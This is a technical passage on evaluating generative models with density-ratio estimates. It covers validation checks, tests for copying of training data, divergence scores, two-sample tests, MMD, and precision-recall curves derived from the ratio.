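To claim that a particular region differs, it is often better to choose the region before counting its samples. Suppose a region contains 60 of 411 real samples and 90 of 1,000 generated ones. Its ratio is 1.62, and the variance formula gives a 95 percent interval of 1.19 to 2.20. If it was one of 20 regions the analyst listed in advance, Bonferroni's correction widens the interval to between 1.01 and 2.60, which barely excludes 1.

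If the analyst found the region by looking for high estimated ratios, correcting for 20 comparisons is not enough, because the search effectively covered far more regions than that. One solution is to use half of the real data to fit the ratio and draw the region's boundary, then count how many samples from the other half and how many newly generated samples fall inside it. The interval will be wider because the count uses half as many real samples, but it needs no correction for the search.

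## Checking the estimate before trusting it

An estimator always returns some ratio, even if it has learned nothing. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* explains why poor training is a bigger problem for density ratios than for ordinary classification. If physicists only use a classifier to sort collisions into histogram bins, poor training makes the measurement less sensitive but doesn't bias it, because they work out the probability of each bin separately. If they use the classifier's output directly as a density ratio, its errors carry over into the measurement. Errors in the ratio also carry over into the evaluation when it is used to judge a generative model.

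### Fit and evaluate on different data

Suppose a generative model is perfect, so that real and generated samples are mixed at random, and a decision tree trained to tell them apart keeps splitting until each leaf holds two samples. By chance, about half of the leaves contain two samples of the same kind, and the estimated ratio there is zero or infinite. The tree correctly classifies all the training samples in these leaves and half of those in the mixed ones, so its training accuracy is about 75 percent. Its accuracy on new samples is 50 percent. Anyone who looked only at the training accuracy would wrongly conclude that the generative model was seriously flawed.

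An evaluation needs separate sets of real data for training the generator, fitting the ratio, and evaluating the fitted ratio. Choosing the number of trees or the kernel width is part of fitting. Fitting the ratio to the generator's training data makes a generator that has overfitted those data look better than it is.

Splitting the data between training and testing leaves less for each. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, study how to recover some of the loss. They test whether labels drawn from a classifier's predicted probabilities can be distinguished from real labels. A second classifier, the distinguisher, learns to tell the two sets apart. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pair, one from each set, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Computing the AUC on the distinguisher's training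 data, which they call double dipping, invalidates the test.

Their simplest remedy is to train on one half of the data and compute the AUC on the other. The alternative is cross-fitting, which divides the data into, for example, five parts, scores each part with a distinguisher trained on the other four, and averages the results. This uses every sample for both training and scoring, but no distinguisher scores a sample it was trained on. Because the five distinguishers share most of their training data, the usual formula for the error of an average does not obviously apply. Chen and Lei prove that a normal approximation still works if the distinguisher is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training sample hardly changes its predictions.

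In 500 simulations with no real difference to detect, at sample sizes from 1,000 to 3,000, the target false alarm rate was 5 percent. The split test's rate was 4.4 to 5.4 percent, and cross-fitting's was 3.6 to 5.2 percent. Cross-fitting detected real differences more often, as expected, since each distinguisher trains on 80 percent of the data instead of 50. Cross-fitting also suits density ratios, although the proof covers only Chen and Lei's setting. A single split is safer for very unstable estimators, such as the tree with two samples per leaf.

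### Compare real data with real data

The next check is a null split, which estimates the density ratio between two random halves of the real data. This ratio should be 1 everywhere. If many intervals exclude 1, the estimator is overfitting or its intervals are too narrow.

Awaya and colleagues ran this check in their microbiome study. They divided 1,641 training samples into two halves of about 820, fitted the Bayesian trees, and evaluated the ratio at 411 held-out test samples. The 95 percent interval contained 1 at all 411 samples.

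This is good evidence against false alarms, but it doesn't measure power, the ability to detect a real difference, because an estimator that returned 1 everywhere would also have passed. The Bayesian trees have an advantage on this test because their prior favours a ratio of 1.

The main comparison gives some evidence that the method can detect real differences in data of this kind. Even for MB-GAN, the generator that did best by this measure, the intervals excluded 1 at about half of the test samples, and the null split makes it less likely that these exclusions are all artefacts. Since nobody knows the true ratio for MB-GAN, we can't tell how many differences the method missed. The main comparison also seems to have used the same test samples to fit the ratio and to report the intervals. The null split used fresh samples for evaluation, so it would not have revealed errors caused by that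 reuse.

Many people in the microbiome studies gave several samples, and Awaya and colleagues ignored this repetition for the purpose of demonstration. A random split of the data can put samples from the same person in both halves, which makes the halves more alike than two groups of different people would be. Splitting by person is a harder test, and the right one if the model is supposed to represent new people.

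The split is also worth repeating, because false exclusions come in clusters and a single split may have none. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) did this in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* for tests that compare embeddings of music, audio and images. They ran 20 comparisons of unaltered real samples in each setting. At a 5 percent error rate, one false alarm in 20 was expected, and their main experiments had at most three.

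### Check that the ratio averages 1

The true ratio averages 1 over the model distribution if the model can produce everything that occurs in the real data. The check is to average the estimate over m newly generated samples:

(1/m) Σ r̂(x_j) ≈ 1.

The samples have to be new because KLIEP and rescaled classifiers force this average to be 1 on the samples used to fit them. If the average is 1.3 and noise can't explain the difference, the estimated ratios are too high overall. An average below 1 can mean that the estimated ratios are too low overall, or that the model misses part of the real data, as in the five-category example, where the true average is 0.9.

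Some estimators can fail because of how they are designed. *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (2022) describes one whose training determines the ratio only up to a factor that can vary with the data. Dividing the estimates by their average does not generally remove this factor.

Checking that the estimated ratio averages 1 over generated samples is a weak test if real and generated data barely overlap, because a few samples with huge ratios then dominate the average. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means δ apart, the true ratio's variance over the model distribution is e^(δ²) − 1. With 1,000 generated samples, the standard error of the average is 0.04 for δ = 1, 0.23 for δ = 2, and 94 for δ = 4. At δ = 4, even the true ratio would usually average far below 1.

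The relative density ratio avoids both problems. Its average over an equal mix of real and generated data is exactly 1, whether or not the supports match. The ratio also stays between 0 and 2, so the standard error of that average with 1,000 samples is at most about 0.03.

However, an inaccurate estimate can easily pass this check. An estimate of 1 everywhere passes perfectly, and so does one whose errors cancel in the average. In the five-category example, the true ratios for A and C are 0.8 and 2, but if we estimated both as 1, the average would still be 0.9.

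### Reweight the generated data

A closure test uses the estimated ratio to correct the generated data. It weights each generated sample by its ratio and compares the weighted samples with held-out real data, usually one variable at a time. For example, if the weighted samples still contain too few people over 80, the estimate is wrong for that age group, unless the model generates no one that old.

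Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that any visible disagreement shows that the classifier is unreliable, but that it can still be wrong when each variable agrees on its own. Suppose half of the people in a survey are over 50 and half own their home. In reality, 80 percent of the older people own their home, as do 20 percent of the younger people. The model gets both totals right but generates age and ownership independently. The true ratio is 1.6 for older owners and younger renters, and 0.4 for everyone else. An estimate of 1 everywhere misses this, even though the distributions of age and ownership both match.

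Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara compared pairs of variables as well as single ones. Comparing pairs would catch this error but can miss others. Suppose real people always answer yes to an even number of three yes-or-no questions, with each such combination of answers equally common, while the model answers each question at random. The real and generated data then match on every single question and every pair, but the true ratio is 2 for half of the possible combinations and 0 for the other half.

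A stricter test is to train a second classifier to distinguish the weighted generated samples from real ones. If the weights are right, its AUC on new data should be close to 0.5. But Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that an AUC near 0.5 can also mean that the classifier failed to learn. The second classifier should therefore be more flexible than the first or of a different kind. Before relying on it, evaluators should check that it can detect a known difference.

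It also helps to check the sizes of the ratios directly, by sorting new samples into groups with similar estimated ratios and counting the real and generated samples in each group. If the group with estimates near 2 contains 600 of 10,000 real samples and 450 of 10,000 generated ones, the actual ratio there is about 1.33. The estimate is too far from 1, which is typical of overfitting.

Large weights make closure tests noisy. With a shift of 2 between the normal distributions, 1,000 weighted samples give only as much precision as about 18 unweighted ones, so an apparent match may be weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Weighting both sets as in the balancing loss and comparing them region by region is steadier, because a generated sample with a ratio of 100 then has a weight of only 10.

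### Remove something and see whether the estimator finds it

An estimate of 1 everywhere passes a null split and can pass the average check and simple closure tests. To rule it out, the evaluator has to test the estimator on samples that are known to differ. The evaluator can split the real data in two as before, remove a known part of one half, and estimate the ratio of the intact half to the altered one.

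Suppose we split the data into two equal sets and remove half of a group that makes up 10 percent of one set. The group's share of that set falls to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent, so the true ratio of the intact set's density to the altered set's is 1.9 inside the group. Outside it, the ratio is 0.95, because everything else has become slightly more common in the altered set. A useful estimator should find the right group and come reasonably close to both values.

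Sample size limits which differences the estimator can detect. With 820 samples on each side, as in the microbiome null split, the variance formula for categories gives a typical 95 percent interval of 1.33 to 2.71 for this group. For a group that makes up 2 percent of the data, removing half gives an interval of 0.86 to 4.54, which includes 1. These intervals assume we know which group to count, and an estimator that has to find the group will do worse. Planting smaller and smaller differences shows roughly how small a difference the estimator can detect.

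The replacements for the removed samples need care. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of the largest of ten clusters and at first filled the gap by resampling the remaining data, which made 8 to 10 percent of the sample duplicates. Their two more sensitive tests detected duplicates in every run even when nothing had been removed. An evaluator could easily have taken this for success at finding the missing cluster. They solved the problem by taking the replacements from a reserve of unused real data. One of the two tests then found the loss in all 50 runs with one audio embedding and in none of 20 with another. (For this comparison, they had cancelled the shift in the overall mean that the removal caused.)

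A test that detects one kind of difference may miss another. With 780 samples per side, the default versions of two popular distances detected a small shift of the mean in every run. They detected a rotation of the data, which moved the distribution at least as far but left its mean unchanged, in at most 4 of 20 runs. With 10,000 image samples per side, one of the two defaults detected the rotation in every run, but the other still missed it in most. None of these tests estimates a density ratio, but any estimator may also detect some differences and miss others, so the differences planted to check it should resemble the faults one expects in the model.

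A measure should give the right value as well as move in the right direction. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compared real photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes with sets of real photographs from fewer and fewer classes. Recall is a common estimate of support coverage. If each class has its own region, the true coverage is the share of classes that remain.

| Classes kept | Share of classes | Estimated recall |
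|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.711 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.558 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.454 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.362 |

Recall fell at every step, which counts as a correct response in the paper. But it was too low when no classes were missing and more than three times too high when nine tenths of them were. *CADMA* (2026) found a similar problem. Several existing measures still gave high recall after most of the samples in six clusters had been gradually moved into a seventh. A fidelity score for tabular data did even worse in *Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data* (2025), where removing 90 percent of the most common values from one data set of network traffic changed the score by only 0.6 percent.

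Räisä and colleagues recommend both removing clusters one at a time and thinning many at once. Thinning is the more relevant test for a density ratio, because the ratio should change long before a cluster disappears.

### Test for copies of the training data

A generator that returns random training examples looks perfect when compared with its training set. It may look nearly as good when compared with held-out data, because the training set is also a sample from the real distribution. An estimator will give a ratio near 1 in both comparisons unless it is flexible enough to pick out individual points. Detecting copying therefore requires a separate test of how close the generated samples are to particular training examples.

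Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use held-out data to determine how close is too close. For each held-out sample and each generated sample, they measure the distance to the nearest training example. If the model does not copy, a generated sample should be farther away than a held-out one in about half of all pairs. Let U be the number of pairs in which the generated sample is farther away, out of n held-out and m generated samples. The test statistic is

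Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

With 100 samples of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and the denominator of Z is about 409. If the generated sample is farther from the training data in only 3,500 pairs, instead of the expected 5,000, Z is −1,500/409, or about −3.7, which is strong evidence that the generated samples are too close to the training data. A large positive Z means they are farther from the training data than real samples are, which suggests a poor fit.

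A model can copy its training data in one region and underfit in another. Meehan and colleagues tested a generator of handwritten digits that had a Z of −8.54 in one region, which indicates copying, and +3.30 in another, which indicates underfitting. Pooling such regions could hide the copying, so the test first divides the data into cells by clustering the training set. It then computes Z in each cell that has at least 20 held-out and 20 generated samples, and averages the results, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out data.

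The copying test was checked on a model that adds random noise to training examples, which produces near-copies when the noise is very small. The copying score was close to zero at the noise level that best fitted new data, and it fell sharply at lower noise levels. Precision, recall and the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances, barely changed. The score was also negative for BigGAN, an image generator, on three ImageNet classes at most settings.

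This last result is less conclusive than it sounds. The test set had only 50 images per class, enough for three cells, and two cells that the paper shows as examples of copying scored only −1.46 and −1.00. Most of BigGAN's settings also restrict it to typical images, which tend to lie close to training examples even if the model copies nothing.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. Comparing pixels is unreliable, so Meehan and colleagues used embeddings for images. The held-out data must be independent of the training data. If both contain samples from the same people, the held-out samples will be unusually close to the training set and copying will look normal. When no held-out data are left, the later detector defined in *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) may help, because it uses only the training set and as many generated samples as necessary.

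### When diffusion models start to memorize

Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, usually learn to produce new examples before they begin to copy their training examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this order in several image and text models, including Stable Diffusion, and suggests stopping training early.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tracked when memorization began in models trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its similarity to some training image exceeded a threshold in an embedding designed to detect copies. The training time before memorization grew in proportion to the number of training images, and larger models began memorizing sooner. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*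 (2026) derives the same proportional growth in theory for the period between learning and memorizing.

Marion and Wu measured two standard distances between generated and real images. Each distance was almost the same whether they used training or test images, even as the model went from generating new images to generating copies. This would be expected if the training and test sets have nearly the same distribution. The change was visible in the model's loss, which began to rise on test images while still falling on training images, but computing the loss requires access to the model.

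Model size can strongly affect how much a model memorizes. In an experiment in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the largest network memorized more than 95 percent of its training examples within 4,000 passes through the data, while the smallest had memorized barely 10 percent after 100,000 passes. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) likewise found that larger models need more training images before they stop memorizing.

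Marion and Wu argue that models trained on very large data sets rarely memorize much because training ends long before they would. Someone training a large model on a few thousand medical records can't rely on this, and should run a copying test on the exact version of the model that will produce the data, since a few more hours of training could change the result.

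## From the ratio to a score, a test and a precision-recall curve

An estimate that passes these checks still has a separate value at every sample, which makes it hard to compare versions of a model. Averaging the ratio gives a single score for ranking them, and shuffling the labels "real" and "generated" shows whether a score is larger than chance would produce. Splitting the data at different values of the ratio gives a precision-recall curve, which shows separately how much of the real data the model misses and how much of its output is unrealistic.

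### Scores computed from the ratio

Any f-divergence can serve as a score if we put the estimated ratio in place of the true one and sample averages in place of expectations. For uLSIF the natural choice is the Pearson divergence, which uses f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Volker and colleagues estimate it as

PE = (average of r̂ over the real samples) − ½ (average of r̂² over the generated samples) − ½.

This score equals −J − ½, where J is the least-squares loss, so it takes almost no extra computation once the ratio has been fitted. The true ratio has the lowest expected loss, so on held-out data an inaccurate estimate can only make the expected score too low.

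The balancing loss gives the squared Hellinger distance in the same way:

H² = 1 − ½ (average of 1/√r̂ over the real samples + average of √r̂ over the generated samples).

A shorter formula, 1 minus the average of √r̂ over the generated samples, has the same value when the ratio is exact but lacks this protection. If the model is perfect but the estimated ratio is ¼ everywhere, the shorter formula gives 0.5, a large distance, when the true distance is 0. The full formula gives −0.25, which shows that the estimate is wrong because a distance can't be negative.

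The squared Hellinger distance is a safer score than the Pearson divergence for models that may leave out part of the data. In the five-category example, suppose uLSIF has one indicator per category and the samples match the true proportions. The Pearson score is 1.0 with a penalty of λ = 0.01 and 10.0 with λ = 0.001. The whole increase comes from category D, which the model never produces, and the true Pearson divergence is infinite. The same two fits give squared Hellinger distances of 0.095 and 0.106, close to the true value of 0.111.

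Statisticians who release synthetic survey data often use the propensity mean squared error (pMSE) instead. They train a classifier to predict π̂, the probability that a record is synthetic, and calculate how far the predictions stray from the overall share of synthetic records:

pMSE = (1/N) Σ (π̂ᵢ − m/N)²,

where N = n + m is the total number of records. With equal sample sizes, the correct prediction is 1/(1 + r), so the pMSE is also a function of the density ratio. Its true value is then ⅛ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q), which is an f-divergence with a maximum of 0.25. For the five-category model it is 0.031.

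Overfitting makes the pMSE positive even for perfect synthetic data. For a logistic regression with k parameters, including the constant, its expected value in that case is

((k − 1)/N) · (n/N)² · (m/N).

With 1,000 records of each kind and five parameters, the expected value is 0.00025. Dividing the pMSE by this value gives the pMSE-ratio, which is about 120 for the five-category model. Doubling the size of both samples would double the ratio, so pMSE-ratios are comparable only between data sets of the same size. For classifiers other than logistic regression, resampling can provide the expected value.

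### How often the scores rank models correctly

A score for comparing models should at least rank a better model above a worse one. Volker and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Most of the variables were normally distributed and correlated, while the last one or the last five were powers of earlier variables plus noise. They generated synthetic data from three models. The crudest matched only the means and variances, the next also matched the correlations, and the best also reproduced the curved relationships.

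They then repeated the comparison with mixed data of three categorical and five continuous variables. The crudest model generated each categorical variable independently, the next got the categorical variables right but ignored their connection with the continuous ones, and the best was correct. The table shows the percentage of 500 simulations in which each score ranked all three models correctly. Guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time.

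| Data and number of records | Pearson (uLSIF) | Nearest-neighbour KL | MMD | pMSE, tree | pMSE, logistic | pMSE, logistic with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, 100 | 65 | 86 | 75 | 35 | 22 | 36 |
| 25 variables, 100 | 63 | 93 | 63 | 32 | 23 | – |
| 50 variables, 100 | 54 | 83 | 51 | 37 | 34 | – |
| 5 variables, 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 21 | 31 |
| 25 variables, 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 24 | 2 |
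| 50 variables, 1,000 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 87 | 33 | – |
| 50 variables, 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 31 | 1 |
| Mixed, 100 | 14 | 51 | 30 | 24 | 14 | – |
| Mixed, 1,000 | 99 | 99 | 72 | 59 | 13 | 99 |
| Mixed, 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 14 | 100 |

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance explained below. A dash means the logistic regression had too many parameters for the sample.

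More data did not help the plain logistic regression. A weighted sum of the variables can detect differences in their means, but all three models had the right means. Adding interactions lets the regression detect wrong correlations, but not missing curved relationships. With 25 variables and 1,000 records, it ranked the models correctly in only 2 percent of simulations, far less often than guessing would. Volker and colleagues explain that modelling the curves adds variance to the synthetic data, which raises the pMSE and makes the better model look worse. On the mixed data, the same regression was nearly perfect because its interactions happened to include the differences between the three models. A logistic pMSE is therefore reliable only if the analyst knows what kind of error to expect.

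The nearest-neighbour method did best on small samples. For each real record, it compares the distance to the k-th nearest real record with the distance to the k-th nearest synthetic one. If the k-th nearest synthetic record is much farther away, the density ratio there is high. The estimate at any single record is noisy, and Volker and colleagues found it much more variable than uLSIF's in the middle of one-dimensional distributions. But the score is an average over all records, which cancels much of this noise. Averaging can't recover a difference that a smoother fit has removed.

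Other simulation results support this explanation. With 100 mixed records, using only the nearest neighbour raised the success rate from 51 to 73 percent. Fixing uLSIF's settings at more flexible values, instead of choosing them by cross-validation, raised its rate from 14 to 57 percent. The best fit for ranking models may therefore be too coarse to show where a model goes wrong, so it can make sense to fit the ratio twice, once for each purpose.

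Volker and colleagues also scored synthetic versions of records for 5,000 people from the U.S. Current Population Survey. Many people in the survey receive no social security payments or pay no property tax. A method that modelled these zeros separately had an average Pearson divergence of 0.104 over five synthetic data sets, compared with 0.405 for one that did not. The gap was much larger than the variation between data sets from the same method. Either value is hard to interpret alone, but comparing them gives a reason to prefer the method that modelled the zeros separately.

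### Turning a score into a test

The most familiar two-sample test trains a classifier to tell real from generated samples on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation. For the five-category model this is 0.60. With 500 held-out samples of each kind, the standard error at chance level is about 0.016, so an accuracy of 0.60 would be about six standard errors above chance, which is very strong evidence of a difference.

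Accuracy uses only whether each ratio is above or below 1, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.655 in the example, uses the order of all the ratios. Neither measures well how serious the difference between real and generated data is. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues point out in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) that a barely visible artefact can give a classifier high accuracy, so the better of two models may get the worse result.

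A permutation test can turn any of these scores into a p-value:

1. Compute the score for the real and generated samples.
2. Pool the samples and shuffle the labels "real" and "generated".
3. Repeat the whole calculation with the shuffled labels, including any fitting and tuning.
4. Do this B times and count how many of the shuffled scores are at least as large as the original one.

The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1). The formula adds 1 to both numbers because, if the distributions are the same, the original labels are one of B + 1 equally plausible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

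Step 3 can require fitting a neural network a thousand times. Skipping the refits would make the test invalid, because only the original score would benefit from overfitting. A faster procedure fits the ratio once on half of the data and shuffles labels only in the other half. This test is valid even if the fit is poor, but it leaves less data for fitting and testing. If the data contain several records per person, the shuffling has to keep each person's records together.

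### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the ratio altogether. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two samples are, and compares similarities within each set with similarities between the sets:

MMD² = (average k between two real samples) + (average k between two generated samples) − 2 (average k between a real and a generated sample).

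For the five categories, let k be 1 if two samples belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. The three averages are 0.30, 0.36 and 0.31, so MMD² is 0.04. With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of (p − q)² over the categories. A, C, D and E each contribute 0.01, although their density ratios are 0.8, 2, infinite and 0. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of the real data and is missing from the generated data would add 0.000001 to MMD², but 0.0005 to the squared Hellinger distance.

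MMD also doesn't show the direction of a difference. Chen (2026) explains in *What FID Hides* that when generated samples are too alike, their average similarity rises above the level shuffled labels would produce, while the real samples' average similarity may fall below it. MMD effectively adds these two deviations, and in high dimensions they largely cancel. With 100 samples of 100-dimensional data, a popular form of MMD detected a 5 to 25 percent reduction in spread less than a quarter of the time.

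Chen's remedy adds the difference between the two within-set similarities. This difference is large when the similarities move in opposite directions, and its sign shows which set is too concentrated. The resulting diagnostic combines three such pairs of statistics and gets its p-value by permutation. Chen applied it to two image generators with a guidance setting, which makes images follow their labels more closely but reduces their variety. At high guidance, the diagnostic correctly showed that the images were too alike. Unlike the density ratio, however, the sign describes the set as a whole and can't show which images are missing.

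### Tests built on generative processes

Several tests from 2026 use the mathematics of modern image generators, which learn to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, pair each real image X with a generated image Y and blend them. If the two distributions are the same, an equal blend contains no information about which image was real, so the average of Y − X given the blend is zero. If the distributions differ, the blend usually contains some information about which image was real.

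The test looks for such clues with a network that receives blends of each pair in mirrored proportions, such as 30–70 and 70–30. It multiplies the network's output by the actual difference Y − X, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a total for the pair. These totals average zero if the distributions are the same. Wang and colleagues train the network on half of the pairs to make the average total as large as possible relative to the spread of the totals, then compute the totals for the other half. Randomly flipping the signs of these totals gives a p-value without rerunning the network.

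Wang and colleagues used 1,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and 1,000 images from each of four generators. The table shows the power of four tests, in percent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Test | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending test | 32 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| MMD with many kernels | 17 | 27 | 79 | 18 |
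| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 | 8 | 28 | 15 |
| Classifier scores | 8 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

A version of the blending test whose network learned to predict Y − X had a power of only 10 to 35 percent. The classifier test's power was barely higher than its false-alarm rate, probably because a network learns little from 500 images of each kind. Anyone who relied on the classifier test would have wrongly concluded that all four generators were nearly perfect. The ranking of the generators also depended on the measure. StyleGAN-XL had the best Fréchet distance of the four, but every test detected it more often than it detected ScoreSDE. In some cases this gap was within the margin of error.

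*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) uses a similar symmetry but trains no network, so it can use all the data for the test. It mixes every real sample with every generated one and adds noise, once with more weight on the real sample and once with the weights reversed. If the real and generated distributions are the same, the two sets of mixtures also have the same distribution. The test compares the two sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an f-divergence that stays finite when supports differ, and gets its p-value by permutation.

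One experiment compared 200 images of all ten handwritten digits, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with 200 images of only some of the digits. The table shows the power of the density-ratio test beside that of the best MMD and classifier tests on the same data.

| Missing digits | Mixture test | Best MMD test | Best classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 77% | 62% | 53% |
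| 6 and 8 | 41% | 31% | 26% |
| 8 | 12% | 10% | 10% |

In 88 percent of trials, even the best test failed to detect that an entire digit was missing. A person who labelled the digits would expect about 20 eights in one set and find none in the other, which would happen by chance about once in a million. So if useful labels exist, counting them can be far more powerful than a general test.

Of these tests, the one in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to density-ratio estimation. The test adds noise to the real and generated samples and trains networks to remove it. The ideal denoisers for real and generated data are identical if the two distributions are the same, and otherwise they differ at every noise level. With suitable weights, the differences in their errors add up to the Jeffreys divergence between the noisy distributions.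 This divergence is the average log ratio over real samples minus the average over generated ones. On simulated data and three sets of images, the test's power was up to 33 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's. The statistic is a difference between averages of individual scores, so it also shows which samples contribute most to a rejection.

### Deriving the precision-recall curve

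A test or a divergence gives the same kind of answer for a model that omits half of the data and one that fills half of its output with noise. Sajjadi and colleagues separate these failures by asking how much the two distributions have in common. The model has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ makes up a share α of the generated data and a share β of the real data:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

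Here ν_P is whatever the model misses, and ν_Q is whatever it adds. To find the best possible pairs, fix λ = α/β. At each point, αμ can be no larger than q, and βμ can be no larger than p, which means that αμ can be no larger than λp. Since μ sums to 1, the highest precision and the matching recall are

α(λ) = Σ min(λp(x), q(x)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ.

The smaller of λp and q is λp where the density ratio is below 1/λ, and q everywhere else. So each point on the curve comes from cutting the data at one value of the ratio:

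α(λ) = λ · P(ratio below 1/λ) + Q(ratio at least 1/λ).

Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, extended the definition from a finite number of categories to arbitrary distributions. For the five-category model, three cuts give the following points:

| λ | Cut at a ratio of | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
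| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Raising λ further leaves precision at 0.9 while recall falls to zero, and lowering it leaves recall at 0.9 while precision falls to zero. These two limits of 0.9 are the model's fidelity and support coverage, respectively. The model could reach both at once if its only faults were missing D and wrongly producing E, but it also produces A and C in the wrong proportions. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance.

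The end points alone can be misleading. In the earlier example, where extra zeros replaced 90 percent of the other handwritten digits, both end points are 1, but precision and recall at λ = 1 are both 0.19.

### Classifier errors and the curve

Simon and colleagues showed that the formula for α(λ) is a weighted sum of a classifier's two error rates. Suppose a classifier labels a sample "real" if its ratio is at least 1/λ. Then

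α(λ) = λ · (share of real samples labelled "generated") + (share of generated samples labelled "real").

In the example with λ = 1, the classifier labels B, C and D as real. It misclassifies 40 percent of the real samples, all from A, and 40 percent of the generated samples, from B and C. The two error rates sum to 0.80, as before.

They also proved that any other classifier gives a sum at least as large, so a poor classifier makes the model look better. One that guesses at random is wrong half the time on each set, so at λ = 1 its errors add up to 1, the value for a perfect model. Their algorithm fits a classifier on one part of the data, tries every cut on the other part, and keeps the smallest sum for each λ to get as close as possible to the true curve. With few test samples, choosing the smallest sum makes the model look slightly worse than it should.

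Because the algorithm tries every cut, it needs only the order of the estimated ratios. An estimator that puts the samples in the right order but exaggerates every ratio still gives the correct curve. The Pearson and Hellinger scores depend on the actual values of the ratios.

Sajjadi and colleagues had used a simpler estimate. They embedded the images with a neural network, sorted them into 20 clusters, and compared the shares of real and generated images in each cluster. Clustering can hide errors. If A and C shared a cluster, the five-category model from earlier would seem to reach 0.9 on both precision and recall at once. The method still worked well for whole classes that were added or missing. With five classes as the real data, adding a sixth to the comparison set lowered precision, and leaving out one of the five lowered recall. The Fréchet distance was similar in both cases.

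*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) compares two models that generate images of digits. One produced all ten digits, sometimes with incoherent shapes, while the other produced clean images of only half of them. The second model had the better Fréchet distance, 8.80 against 17.06. Their precision-recall curves revealed both the first model's incoherent shapes and the second's missing digits.

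*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curve by counting real and generated neighbours around each test sample, which requires no neural-network training. The estimate provably converges to the true curve if the number of neighbours grows with the sample size, but more slowly. The paper's error bound for a related method, which counts samples within a fixed distance, worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Neither method therefore removes the need to learn a good embedding or classifier for images.

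MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies a similar idea to text. It embeds human and machine-written passages with a language model, clusters them, and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. It then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each distribution to mixtures of the two. These divergences stay finite even if one distribution has no passages in a cluster. Plotting them against each other for different mixtures, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a curve, and the area under it is the score. Sykes and colleagues single out the theory behind such curves as an exception in a field where many scores have no proof of convergence. A MAUVE score still depends on the language model and the clusters, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same ones.

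### Scores that count nearest neighbours

In practice, most people who report "precision" and "recall" for images mean neither the curve nor its exact end points. They use scores that approximate each support by drawing a ball around every sample, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that these versions of precision and recall could fail to recognize two identical distributions and were sensitive to outliers. They proposed Density and Coverage as replacements. (Density here is the name of a score, not a probability density.)

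| Score | Balls around | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | real samples | share of generated samples inside at least one ball |
| Recall | generated samples | share of real samples inside at least one ball |
| Density | real samples | average number of balls around a generated sample, divided by k |
| Coverage | real samples | share of balls with at least one generated sample inside |

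Outliers distort these scores because they have no close neighbours, so their balls are huge. In 32 dimensions, a ball with twice the radius has about four billion times the volume. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, using 25,000 samples from a 32-dimensional normal distribution and one real outlier. They shifted the generated data toward the outlier and away from it by the same distance. A good score would fall equally in both directions, but Precision and Density did not. One bad generated sample distorted Recall in the same way, because its ball grew as the other generated samples moved away, until it covered the real data.

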